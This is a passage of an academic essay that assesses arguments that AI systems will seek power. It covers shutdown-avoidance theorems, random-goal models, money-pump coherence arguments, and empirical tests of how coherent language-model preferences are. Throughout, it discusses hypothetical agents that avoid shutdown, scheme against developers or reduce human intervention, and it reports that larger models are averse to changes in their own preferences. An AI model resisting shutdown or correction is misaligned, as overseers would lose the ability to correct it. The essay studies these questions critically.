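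Suppose Dreamland has 100 states, and the only alternatives are the cherry and the apple. If all 102 outcomes have different values and every arrangement is equally likely, the player's favorite outcome is in Dreamland 98 percent of the time. Suppose instead that the Dreamland states are all worth about 10, all about 5 or all about 0, differing from one another by less than 1, and the fruits have the other two values. The player enters Dreamland only when its states are worth about 10, which is true in two of the six arrangements, just as when shutdown was a single state.

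The best reply is that agents can value all the Dreamland states equally without valuing everything else equally. Many agents may care about the difference between a cherry and an apple, even if they don't care whether they count 40 sheep or 41. If so, the count still favors staying out of Dreamland. But this reply assumes something about which differences agents care about, so the count is no longer independent of their goals.

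It would not be safe to rely on Dreamland either. A system that wants cherries would still want them after someone added a thousand places to count sheep. By the same reasoning, a system that wanted to shut down would not carry on just because someone added a thousand kinds of fruit.

### Goals that fit the training

Turner himself has warned against assuming that a trained system pursues reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) imagines an AI whose training has reinforced its thoughts about trash. The AI considers pressing a button that would reinforce the decision to press it. Turner sees no reason for the AI to press it, because training never reinforced thoughts about obtaining reinforcement. On his account, reward changes how a system makes decisions, but the system need not pursue it. He adds that if reward always became the learner's target, a learning algorithm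 could force you to become a drug addict.

The theorem about retargetable training doesn't assume that the system wants its reward. But even if most reward functions favor survival, it doesn't follow that most trained systems will have goals that require survival.

Krakovna and Kramar try to close this gap. They accept that an agent may not learn to optimize its training reward, and that training does not pick goals at random from all possible goals. They therefore consider only the "training-compatible goal set", which contains every reward function under which the agent's behavior in training was optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the agent's behavior fit both the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

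#### The shutdown choice in a new situation

In this setting, the agent arrives in a state it never visited in training and can't get back to any state it did visit. One action shuts it down, which earns the reward of the shutdown state once. The other actions lead to further unfamiliar states, including some that the agent can keep revisiting. All rewards are zero or higher.

Let V be the discounted number of visits the agent can make to one of these revisitable states. If the agent can reach the state in t steps and then stay there,

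V = γ^(t − 1)/(1 − γ)

When γ is 0.9, a revisitable state that the agent can enter immediately has a V of 10. If V is greater than 1 and the agent shuts down, its reward for shutdown must be larger than its reward for the revisitable state. Swapping those two rewards makes the agent keep running.

Every revisitable state with a V above 1 provides such an exchange, and each exchange gives a different result because it puts the larger reward in a different place. So if there are n of these states, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals favor avoiding shutdown. More patient agents have a higher n. With γ at 0.9, a state counts if the agent can reach it within 22 steps and stay there, and with γ at 0.99, the limit is 459 steps.

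The exchanged reward function must also belong to the training-compatible set. Krakovna and Kramar argue that it does, because the exchange affects only states the agent never visited in training. But this argument also requires that the agent could not have reached those states during training, which they do not list as an assumption. If the agent could have reached them, a large reward there might have made a different action optimal, and the exchanged function would not fit what the agent did.

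The requirement that rewards not be negative also matters. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 once if it shuts down, or 1 at every step if it stays in another state. With γ at 0.9, staying yields a total discounted reward of 10, so the agent stays. If we subtract 2 from both rewards, shutting down yields −1 and staying yields −10, so the agent shuts down. Designers often use negative rewards, penalizing each step to make an agent finish quickly.

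#### Are all compatible goals equally likely?

Krakovna and Kramar turn the proof's share of goals into a forecast by assuming that the agent learns a goal, that training picks this goal uniformly at random from those compatible with training, and that the agent pursues it optimally. They call these simplifying assumptions and hope that future work will investigate how likely they are to hold. The result still idealizes the agent as optimal, since it follows an optimal policy for whatever goal it has learned, although Clark says the result moves the idealization from optimality to compatibility with training.

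Thorstad disputes the assumption that every set of values that fits a system's past behavior is equally likely. Suppose you come across an unattended pet albino snake for the first time. You could steal it, kill it, use it to scare children or walk away. You would probably walk away, because you have learned about theft in general. But if the assumption were true, the chance that you would walk away would be at most one-half, and it would fall as the number of other options grew. Thorstad argues that language models also learn general features, so a model that won't steal a garden snake probably won't steal an albino one.

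Equal probabilities would also imply that neural networks can't generalize. Most of the functions that fit a set of labelled photographs give arbitrary labels to new ones, yet trained networks usually label new photographs correctly. Similarly, the CoinRun agent learned the wrong goal but applied it systematically, which we would not expect if training had assigned values to unfamiliar states at random.

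In a later essay, *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner rejects the related argument that most goals an AI could learn while performing well in training would lead it to scheme. A scheming AI deceives its developers while planning to gain power. Drawing on work by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, Turner concludes that counting goals in this way provides approximately no evidence.

The best defense of Krakovna and Kramar is that training may teach a system little about shutdown in particular. Thorstad agrees that it would be reasonable to worry about this and to include more shutdown requests in training. But the worry is about how systems generalize from their training data, which Krakovna and Kramar's theorem doesn't address. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) starts with an agent that does not resist shutdown and examines how fragile this behavior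 is, which is a more useful question for a developer.

#### If the agent is inconsistent

Noise weakens Krakovna and Kramar's result but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose every step after the first has a 10 percent chance of a mistake that ends the run with no further reward, and the agent chooses optimally given this risk. With γ at 0.99, a state it can enter immediately and stay in still gets about nine discounted visits, so the exchange still works. But it works only for states within 20 steps, instead of 459, so it probably applies to fewer states.

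A change of objective has a similar effect, because the agent at the fork can count only on the visits it makes before the change. Preference gaps between trajectories of different lengths, as in Thornley's proposal, rule out the exchange completely.

### Gallow's randomly drawn desires

Gallow grants the missing premise for the sake of argument and asks what would follow. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires assign a number to every way the world could be. He draws these numbers at random and works out which act would maximize her expected utility. An act counts as favored if Sia's chance of choosing it from n acts is greater than 1/n. He thinks it is fair to object that a system trained for a task is more likely to want to perform that task than something random, but he sets the objection aside.

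Even on this generous assumption, Gallow finds only three biases. Sia tends to choose acts that leave less to chance, that preserve her desires, and that give her more choices later. He finds no general bias toward survival, resources, technology or cognitive enhancement. Surviving often gives an agent more choices later, and then the third bias may favor it. But whether it does depends on the decision, so he concludes that we should not give Sia better than even odds of protecting her survival. He thinks the three biases at best weakly support the claim that superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe.

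Suppose Sia can have one outcome for certain, a different outcome for certain, or a gamble with equal chances of two others. If the utilities of the four outcomes are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the gamble is best with probability 7/24, or about 29 percent, and each certain outcome is best about 35 percent of the time. This bias against chance arises because the gamble's expected utility is an average of two values, and averages are extreme less often than single values.

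Some kinds of inconsistency would weaken or reverse this bias. If Sia chose more randomly, her probability of choosing each option would move toward one-third. If she always took her second-best option, she would be biased toward chance, choosing the gamble 42 percent of the time, because the gamble is best with probability 7/24 and worst with the same probability. Pac-Man's average survival rate of two-thirds held for any rule that treated the endings symmetrically, but the bias against chance requires an agent that tends to pick its best or worst option.

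Gallow's other two biases also depend on how the agent treats its future. The endorsing traveller has no reason to protect her present desires, because she judges each result by the values she will have at the time. The sophisticated traveller may turn down later choices if she expects to make them badly by her present standards. An agent that picks each step at random has no bias toward later choices.

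### When power ranks an agent's options

Tarsney asks when we can predict that an agent will choose the more powerful of two positions. He measures a position's power by the lotteries the agent could bring about from it. He also draws utility functions at random, and assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility and is certain it will keep maximizing the same utility function.

If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, a random agent is more likely to choose the first. Tarsney also defines a stricter relation, in which the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction. Whatever the agent wants, the larger set then lets it make a better outcome at least slightly more likely, so it will almost surely choose that set and would even accept some small risk of a bad outcome to get it. Money or computing power might expand an agent's options in roughly this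 way.

Real choices rarely fit either relation, because most actions close off some possibilities while opening others. Tarsney also considers relations that allow the outcomes to be relabelled, but they still leave many pairs of positions unranked. He proves that no complete ranking could predict what random agents tend to choose, using an example like this one with ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine with a probability of 1/9 each. In the other, it can raise any one outcome's probability to 3/12, leaving the other nine with 1/12 each.

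| Agent | Expected utility of ruling one out | Expected utility of boosting one |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: nine outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, nine worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

An agent that likes every outcome but one wants protection from that outcome, while an agent that likes only one outcome wants a better chance of reaching it. To predict which position a random agent will choose, we would need to know which kind of agent is more common.

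The exception is near-absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Most expected-utility maximizers would find this attractive, unless they already expected to do well without it or seeking it meant giving up a great deal. Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence is most informative about systems with a good chance of gaining such power. We may learn little from it about systems in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people can't come close to such power and seeking power usually carries great risks.

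Someone can have even absolute power, in his sense, without making anyone else worse off. If several friends are ordering pizza and each would accept any toppings another suggested, each has absolute power over the order. Agents compete for power when they want different things and will not defer to one another.

The result about a set with room to spare does not require complete preferences, though Tarsney doesn't discuss this case. Suppose an agent has gaps in its preferences but prefers at least one outcome, X, to another, Y. Any lottery in the smaller set gives Y some probability. The larger set also contains a lottery that moves a little of that probability from Y to X, which has higher expected utility under every one of the agent's utility functions. So for every plan available in the weaker position, the agent prefers some plan available in the stronger one. The argument also covers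 an agent with preferences only between trajectories of the same length, since it can still prefer one two-hour outcome to another.

Changing objectives are a bigger problem because an agent that doesn't trust its later self may prefer a smaller set of strategies to a larger one that includes them all. Noise matters mainly because Tarsney's sets include every strategy the agent could follow, even those it can't follow reliably. An agent that often makes mistakes does not have near-absolute power, even in a position that would give it to a flawless agent.

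### An argument without random goals

Clark tries to avoid the missing premise with an argument that applies to each goal separately. If humans can override an agent, it may never achieve its goal. Other things being equal, the agent therefore expects to do better if humans are less likely to intervene, so it has an incentive to reduce that likelihood whenever the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. The argument uses no distribution over goals, so objections about permutations do not affect it.

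The argument instead makes strong assumptions about the agent. Clark assumes all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and notes that an agent with deliberately incomplete preferences, like the one Thornley proposes, falls outside the argument. The agent must also treat its goal as settled and believe that human correction would not help it, and the goal must not depend on the survival and welfare of the people who can intervene. Clark concedes that the argument establishes only the direction of the incentive, not its size, so it does not predict what an agent will do. It is also disputed how common agents with settled goals are, and a language model that takes a new objective from each prompt may not be one of them.

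## Whether more capable systems become more coherent

Clark's argument applies only to agents that satisfy all four axioms. Limits like this matter less if AI systems lose their inconsistencies as they improve, because doubts about whether incoherent agents seek power would then be temporary. The usual reason for expecting systems to become more consistent is that inconsistency makes an agent lose things it wants. Philosophers and economists illustrate this with a money pump, a series of trades that an agent accepts one at a time and that leaves it worse off by its own standards.

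### Paying to go around in a circle

Suppose a traveller prefers the coast to the mountains, the mountains to the city, and the city to the coast, and would pay a dollar to switch to a destination she prefers. Her preferences form a cycle, so they violate transitivity. She starts with a ticket to the coast. A trader offers her a ticket to the city in exchange for her ticket and a dollar, and she accepts. He then sells her a ticket to the mountains on the same terms, and after that one to the coast. She now has the ticket she started with and $3 less, and the trader can repeat the same trades.

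A traveller who knew the offers in advance could stop this. Suppose the trader will make only these three offers and leave as soon as she refuses one. She knows that if she accepts the second offer, she will also accept the third and end up back at the coast, which she likes less than the city. She therefore accepts the first offer, refuses the second and goes to the city, a dollar poorer but happy with the trade.

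Foresight does not always help. Suppose she can buy a ticket to the coast now for a dollar, or wait. If she waits, she can take a free ticket to the mountains, or wait again. If she waits twice, she can choose between free tickets to the city and the coast. She knows she would choose the city at the last stage, so one stage earlier she would compare the mountains with the city and take the mountains. At the start, she therefore compares the coast with the mountains and pays the dollar for the coast, though she could have had it free by waiting twice.

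In a 2022 book, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson gives money-pump arguments for each of the four axioms. Many writers on AI risk had already argued that agents that don't maximize expected utility are open to such losses, and that sufficiently advanced systems will avoid these losses and so will maximize expected utility.

### How an agent might become coherent

A money-pump argument does not change any agent by itself, but *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) lists three ways in which losses from money pumps could lead to more coherent agents. An agent may reform its own preferences, its makers may design or select for coherence, and coherent agents may outcompete incoherent ones.

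Grace's main example is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for something worse than the original membership. Some utility function fits any behavior, including this, but Grace replies that coherence depends on the preferences that actually produce the behavior. If the assistant wants its user to have a good membership and more money, but weighs these inconsistently, it has wasted a dollar by its own standards and has a reason to change. She compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy there, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Both couples are behaving the same way, but only the second is likely to drive off, once they agree.

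Grace concentrates on self-reform and has not worked out the other two routes in detail. To reform itself, an agent must be able to notice its inconsistency, care about it and be able to change. Grace acknowledges that an incoherent agent may have no clear reason, by its own standards, to reform. Even if it has one, there may be several ways to reform. The traveller could break her cycle by reversing any one of her three preferences, and each repair would give her a different favorite destination.

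Makers can have their own reasons to remove an inconsistency. In another of Grace's examples, an AI system values red balls more on Tuesdays. This can be coherent, since the day can be part of the outcome. But if the owner refuses to pay $13 for a red ball and the system then buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday, together they have wasted $2, and the owner would want to correct this. But makers may also want some departures from expected utility. Cullen and colleagues, for example, train models to lack preferences between runs of different lengths.

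Competition puts inconsistent agents at a disadvantage only when their inconsistency leads to actual losses. To money-pump an agent, a trader has to know its preferences and control the offers it receives. But inconsistency can also cause losses without a trader. Grace imagines a company that keeps rotating three chief executives with different priorities, so that it spends one week expanding into textiles and the next cutting everything outside its main business.

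Grace leaves open whether advanced AI will be coherent, because nobody knows how strong these forces are. Humans still violate the independence axiom after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution and culture. But she notes that engineers have sometimes achieved in computers what took humans that long.

### Which axioms the pumps support

Thornley argues that no theorem shows that an agent must maximize expected utility to avoid exploitation. He reviewed the theorems that writers on AI risk cite as showing this. Neither von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem nor Savage's is about losses. Dutch book arguments do concern sure losses, but they restrict only beliefs. For example, someone who thinks rain and no rain each have a 60 percent chance will pay 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it rains, and 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it doesn't. She loses 20 cents whatever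 the weather, which gives her a reason to change her probabilities but no reason to change her preferences.

The complete class theorem comes closer because it links maximizing expected utility to avoiding dominated policies, which do worse than some alternative in at least one set of circumstances and better in none. But it assumes completeness and transitivity, so it gives an agent with incomplete preferences no reason to complete them. Thornley traces the mistaken claim to a 2007 paper by Omohundro, who tried to derive expected utility maximization from a lack of vulnerabilities and overlooked completeness.

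The money-pump arguments themselves rely on assumptions about how an agent chooses. Suppose a graduate is torn between law and music, and would be just as torn if the law job paid an extra $500 a year. She gives up an offer of the better-paid law job for a place in an orchestra, then gives up the orchestra for the same law job without the extra $500. She had no preference against either move, yet she now has a job she likes less than the one she was first offered. If she decided each move by tossing a coin, this would happen one time in four.

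Her preferences never force her into this, whereas the traveller with cyclic preferences could avoid her loss only by acting against a preference. Thornley proposes a policy for agents like the graduate: never choose anything you like less than an option you have already turned down. Under this policy, she keeps the orchestra place once she has given up the better-paid law job. The policy blocks every money pump used to argue that preferences must be complete. It also never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming and it can predict its own later choices.

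Sami Petersen gives a formal account of how an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid exploitation by taking its earlier choices into account. Petersen's and Thornley's proposals both make it safe to violate completeness, but an agent that violates transitivity by having a strict preference cycle can still be exploited. Both proposals also require memory. A language model that starts every conversation afresh could not follow Thornley's policy across conversations, because it would not know what it had turned down.

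Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms (transitivity, independence and continuity) all assume completeness, so they don't automatically apply to an agent with gaps. This doesn't prove that such an agent can safely violate those axioms, but the agent may have a separate reason to give up independence. Suppose the graduate has two utility functions. One gives law 10 and music 0, the other gives law 0 and music 10, and both give teaching 4. She has a gap between teaching and each of the other careers. Yet a coin toss between law and music has an expected utility of 5 under both functions, so she prefers the toss to teaching, even though she prefers neither law nor music to teaching.

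*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proposes an axiom that forbids this. Under Negative Dominance, an agent that prefers one lottery to another must prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. The paper proves that preferences with gaps over a rich enough range of outcomes can't satisfy both Negative Dominance and independence, and it explores a theory that rejects independence. An agent that keeps its gaps could therefore end up even further from expected-utility maximization.

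Adam Bales (2025) questions the step from avoiding exploitation to maximizing expected utility. The independence axiom illustrates his doubt well, though he is not defending any one axiom in particular. Someone who violates independence in the familiar way prefers a certain $3,000 to an 80 percent chance of $4,000, but prefers a 20 percent chance of $4,000 to a 25 percent chance of $3,000. Suppose she can have one of two free tickets, each with a 25 percent chance of winning. A winning blue ticket pays $3,000, and a winning red ticket gives her an 80 percent chance of $4,000. She takes red, which gives her a 20 percent chance of $4,000 overall. If it wins, she would rather have the certain $3,000, and a trader lets her switch for a dollar. She ends up with a 25 percent chance of $2,999, when the blue ticket offered the same chance of $3,000.

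She could also take the red ticket and refuse to switch. The philosopher Edward McClennen called this resolute choice in 1990. A resolute agent settles on a plan and carries it out, even if it would now choose differently. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) describes this as cooperation between an agent's present and future selves, and its psychological feasibility as the main problem. A resolute agent can violate independence without losing the dollar, but an agent that decides afresh at every step can still lose it. An agent with cyclic preferences can resolve not to waste money, but it has no best plan to commit to, because for every plan there is another it prefers.

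### Fitting utilities to language models

None of this establishes whether real systems are becoming more coherent. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 18 open and 5 proprietary language models on a set of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They repeatedly asked each model which of two outcomes it preferred, presented each pair in both orders, and pooled the answers. They then fitted a utility function in which each outcome's utility varies randomly around an average, μ, with variance σ². The probability that the model prefers x to y is

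P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the two averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, for example, the model should choose x 84 percent of the time.

The fit improved steadily with scale. In the largest models, preferences among three outcomes formed a cycle less than 1 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for a model that chose at random. Larger models also valued gambles closer to their expected utility. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 percent of the time.

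The evidence on completeness is weaker. Mazeika and colleagues used decisiveness as a stand-in for it, but a model that may answer only "A" or "B" cannot indicate a gap in its preferences. It could have a gap and still choose the same option every time. A better test would be to see how the model responds when one option is slightly improved.

One result from Mazeika and colleagues suggests that larger models may be less consistent over time. They offered models $1,000 now or a different sum up to 60 months later. The larger the model, the better its choices fit hyperbolic discounting, in which the discount rate falls as the delay grows, and the worse they fit a constant rate. Mazeika and colleagues emphasize the weight this puts on the distant future. But Strotz proved that an agent that discounted this way each time it chose would overturn some of its own plans. Mazeika and colleagues did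 not test whether models overturn their plans.

### Ladders of better options

A utility function that fits one list of outcomes may not predict choices about slightly different ones. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and wrote three worse and three better versions of each. After checking these seven-step "ladders", they kept 100. They compared every step with each of 30 fixed statements 20 times, 10 times in each order. Making an option better should never make a coherent model less likely to choose it, so they counted how often the seven win rates against a given statement never fell from one step to the next. Rates of 10, 20, 35, 50, 48, 75 and 90 percent fail because 48 is lower than 50.

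Across 16 model configurations, between 10 and 80 percent of sequences passed, with an average of about 60 percent. This is far better than chance, since seven different win rates in random order would pass only once in 5,040 tries. Misunderstanding the ladders doesn't seem to explain the failures, because when the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one at least 90 percent of the time in every configuration with a reported figure.

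The table shows the six models that Ajayi and colleagues tested both with and without reasoning (thinking in writing before answering). The last column gives the share of sequences with a statistically significant trend across the seven steps.

| Model | Never falls, reasoning off → on | Significant trend, reasoning off → on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% → 58.2% | 86.1% → 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% → 74.3% | 82.3% → 70.0% |
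| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% → 58.6% | 77.2% → 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% → 80.1% | 63.5% → 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% → 74.0% | 89.6% → 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% → 70.7% | 79.1% → 75.8% |

Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning matters more than scale. Nano, the smallest GPT-5.4 model, did better with reasoning than the largest did without it, and Mini beat the largest model both with and without reasoning. The researchers suggest that distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one, might make the small model more coherent. But the size comparison covers only three models from one family. Outside that family, reasoning helped two models by only a few points and made GLM-4.5 Hybrid worse.

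The last column is another reason for caution, because significant trends became less common in all six models with reasoning on. A win rate that stays at zero for all seven steps counts as never falling, but it has no trend. Such a sequence may be sensible if the fixed statement is much better than anything on the ladder, but it doesn't show that the model responds to improvements. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate and the fewest significant trends, and its average win rates were notably flat. Some of the gain from reasoning may therefore come from more all-or-nothing answers.

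### Moral choices and investments

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested whether models make transitive choices in moral trade-offs. They gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4.1 Fast pairs of short descriptions of wrongdoing and asked which was worse. Each described a violation of one of seven principles, such as loyalty, fairness or care for people's physical well-being. The researchers used six levels of severity and two orders of presentation, which gave 12 sets of choices for each model, or 60 in total. They turned reasoning off and read the probability of each answer directly from the model.

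In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking of the seven principles predicted the more probable answer to every pair. Random preferences among seven items would form a single ranking only about once in 400 sets, so the models' choices had considerable structure. Only 8 sets followed a ranking with at least 90 percent probability on every pair, and 6 of those came from GPT-5.2. Thirteen sets were consistent with a model drawing on several rankings and using a different one each time. However, reversing the order of the two descriptions changed the ranking or the pattern of violations in 26 of 30 cases. Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation in one set and as the second least bad when the descriptions in each pair were reversed.

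Investment choices produced far fewer cycles. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked 12 models to choose between portfolios described by an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures risk. When two choices among three portfolios implied a third, every model except Claude 4.5 Haiku (86 percent) made the implied choice at least 95 percent of the time. Four models were perfectly transitive. Every model also preferred portfolios with a higher return and lower risk.

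Two of their other tests share names with von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms but measure something else. "Completeness" means that the model answers with one of the listed labels. "Independence" means that adding a third portfolio, worse than the first two, doesn't change the odds between them. This is close to the menu-independence condition in Thornley's first theorem. The models did worse on this test, scoring from 0.12 to 0.92 out of 1. If a third portfolio changed the odds from 3:1 to 9:1, the score would be 0.5, even though the model's favorite stayed the same.

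These scores partly reflect how sensitive a model's choices are to value. When they are more sensitive, the same small change in how the model values two portfolios has a larger effect on the odds of it choosing one over the other. Gemma 4 31B was the most sensitive of the 12 models and scored lowest, while Llama 3.1 8B was the least sensitive and scored highest. The low scores are therefore weak evidence that a model's ranking of portfolios depends on the menu.

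Buchanan and Foster also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to follow a utility function with a chosen level of risk aversion, and its choices closely matched the target. This partly supports Grace's second route, since developers can apparently train a particular consistent preference into a model, at least for simple choices.

### Why the tests disagree

Averaging answers across conditions explains much of the conflict between Mazeika and colleagues' results and the test on moral choices. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over the six levels of severity and both orders, four of the five models appeared to have a single stable ranking. Averaging can produce a ranking that was not present in the separate answers, as this example with three options shows.

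| Probability of choosing | x over y | y over z | x over z | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First order of presentation | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.40 | Cycle |
| Second order of presentation | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.90 | Cycle |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | x, then y, then z |

Researchers who want to know whether a model has underlying preferences have good reason to pool the two orders in which options are presented. Some models favor whichever option comes first, and pooling helps remove this bias, which doesn't reflect their values. But the bias matters for whether someone could exploit the model, because a trader can choose the order of his offers.

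The tests also set different standards. Mazeika and colleagues counted cycles among three outcomes, while Wasson and colleagues required all seven principles to fit one ranking. Seven principles form 35 groups of three. If each group had a 1 percent chance of forming a cycle, independently of the others, about 30 percent of sets of seven would contain at least one cycle. Cycles among three outcomes can therefore be very rare even when larger sets often fail to fit one ranking.

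The difficulty of the choices matters too. Many of the outcomes on a list of 500 are probably far apart in value, so small inconsistencies rarely reverse a choice. Adjacent steps on a ladder are close together by design, so a small change in win rate is enough to fail the test. Portfolios are easier to compare because they differ in only two numbers. These results are consistent with models that have a rough ranking of outcomes but apply it unreliably when options are close or the wording changes. Larger models may have a better rough ranking without being equally reliable in those cases.

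### Preferences that do not motivate

Even a perfect ranking would not show that a model tries to bring about what it ranks highly. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utility functions to seven models' choices about religions, animal species, countries and policies. The functions predicted 94.4 percent of the choices not used to fit them. Zhou and Ackerman then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. They told the models that if a model's work won, a sponsor would fund either an outcome that model ranked highly or one it ranked low. A panel of other models judged the work without seeing these promises.

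Over 8,400 pairs, the work done for the preferred outcome won 51.2 percent of the time, excluding ties, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. The models could have done better, because when urged to try hard they produced work that won 76.8 percent of the time, with a reliable improvement in 25 of the 28 combinations. They also responded to consequences in some cases. When success would fund something harmful, their work won only 40.5 percent of the time against work from prompts that mentioned no sponsor.

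The models may not have believed in the sponsor, or may have treated the promise as irrelevant to a writing task. Either way, their stated preferences between outcomes did not predict how hard they worked for them. In Thorstad's terms, a coherent ranking of outcomes does not guarantee Goal Pursuit, and most of the evidence that coherence grows with scale is about how models rank outcomes.

### What coherence would add to power-seeking

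If more capable systems do become coherent in what they pursue as well as in what they say, the main effect would be less wasted effort. An agent might have two goals, one that requires controlling more computers and one that requires controlling fewer. Suppose it acts on one of them at random each day, taking one step toward control or one step away. After 100 days it will typically be about 10 steps from where it started, in either direction. An agent that always acted on the same goal would be 100 steps from where it started, toward control or away from it depending on the goal. Coherence makes an agent far more effective at pursuing whichever goal it ends up with, including one that requires less control.

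An incoherent agent can become coherent in different ways, which can leave it with different goals. Suppose Pac-Man prefers death to the cherry, the cherry to the apple, and the apple to death. He can break the cycle by reversing any one of these preferences, and his favorite outcome will be death, the cherry or the apple depending on which one he reverses. If each reversal is equally likely, he has a two in three chance of wanting to survive, the same as an agent that was coherent all along. An agent whose preferences concern which buttons it presses can become perfectly coherent without acquiring any tendency to survive.

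Grace expects most reforms to make a system more goal-directed. She argues that AI systems probably start out caring about ordinary things such as money, points and clicks, so they will end up with a more consistent version of those concerns rather than a preference for some exact sequence of twitches. This seems plausible, and a system that consistently wanted money would often have reason to keep running. But that reason would come from its desire for money, which it had before it became coherent.

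Mazeika and colleagues' measurements give a rough indication of how coherence relates to a preference for power in practice. They scored each outcome by how much power it would give an AI system and compared these scores with the models' utilities. Models moderately favored non-coercive power. Larger models had more coherent preferences than smaller ones but did not favor such power more. Larger models were more opposed to coercive power, with some exceptions.

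On one question, however, larger models did move in the direction that instrumental convergence predicts. They were more averse to futures in which their own preferences had changed, especially when the change reversed a strong preference. This resembles the goal preservation that Omohundro and Bostrom expected. Mazeika and colleagues caution that it doesn't show that current models actively resist such changes, and Zhou and Ackerman's results are another reason not to assume that a model would act on its stated preferences.
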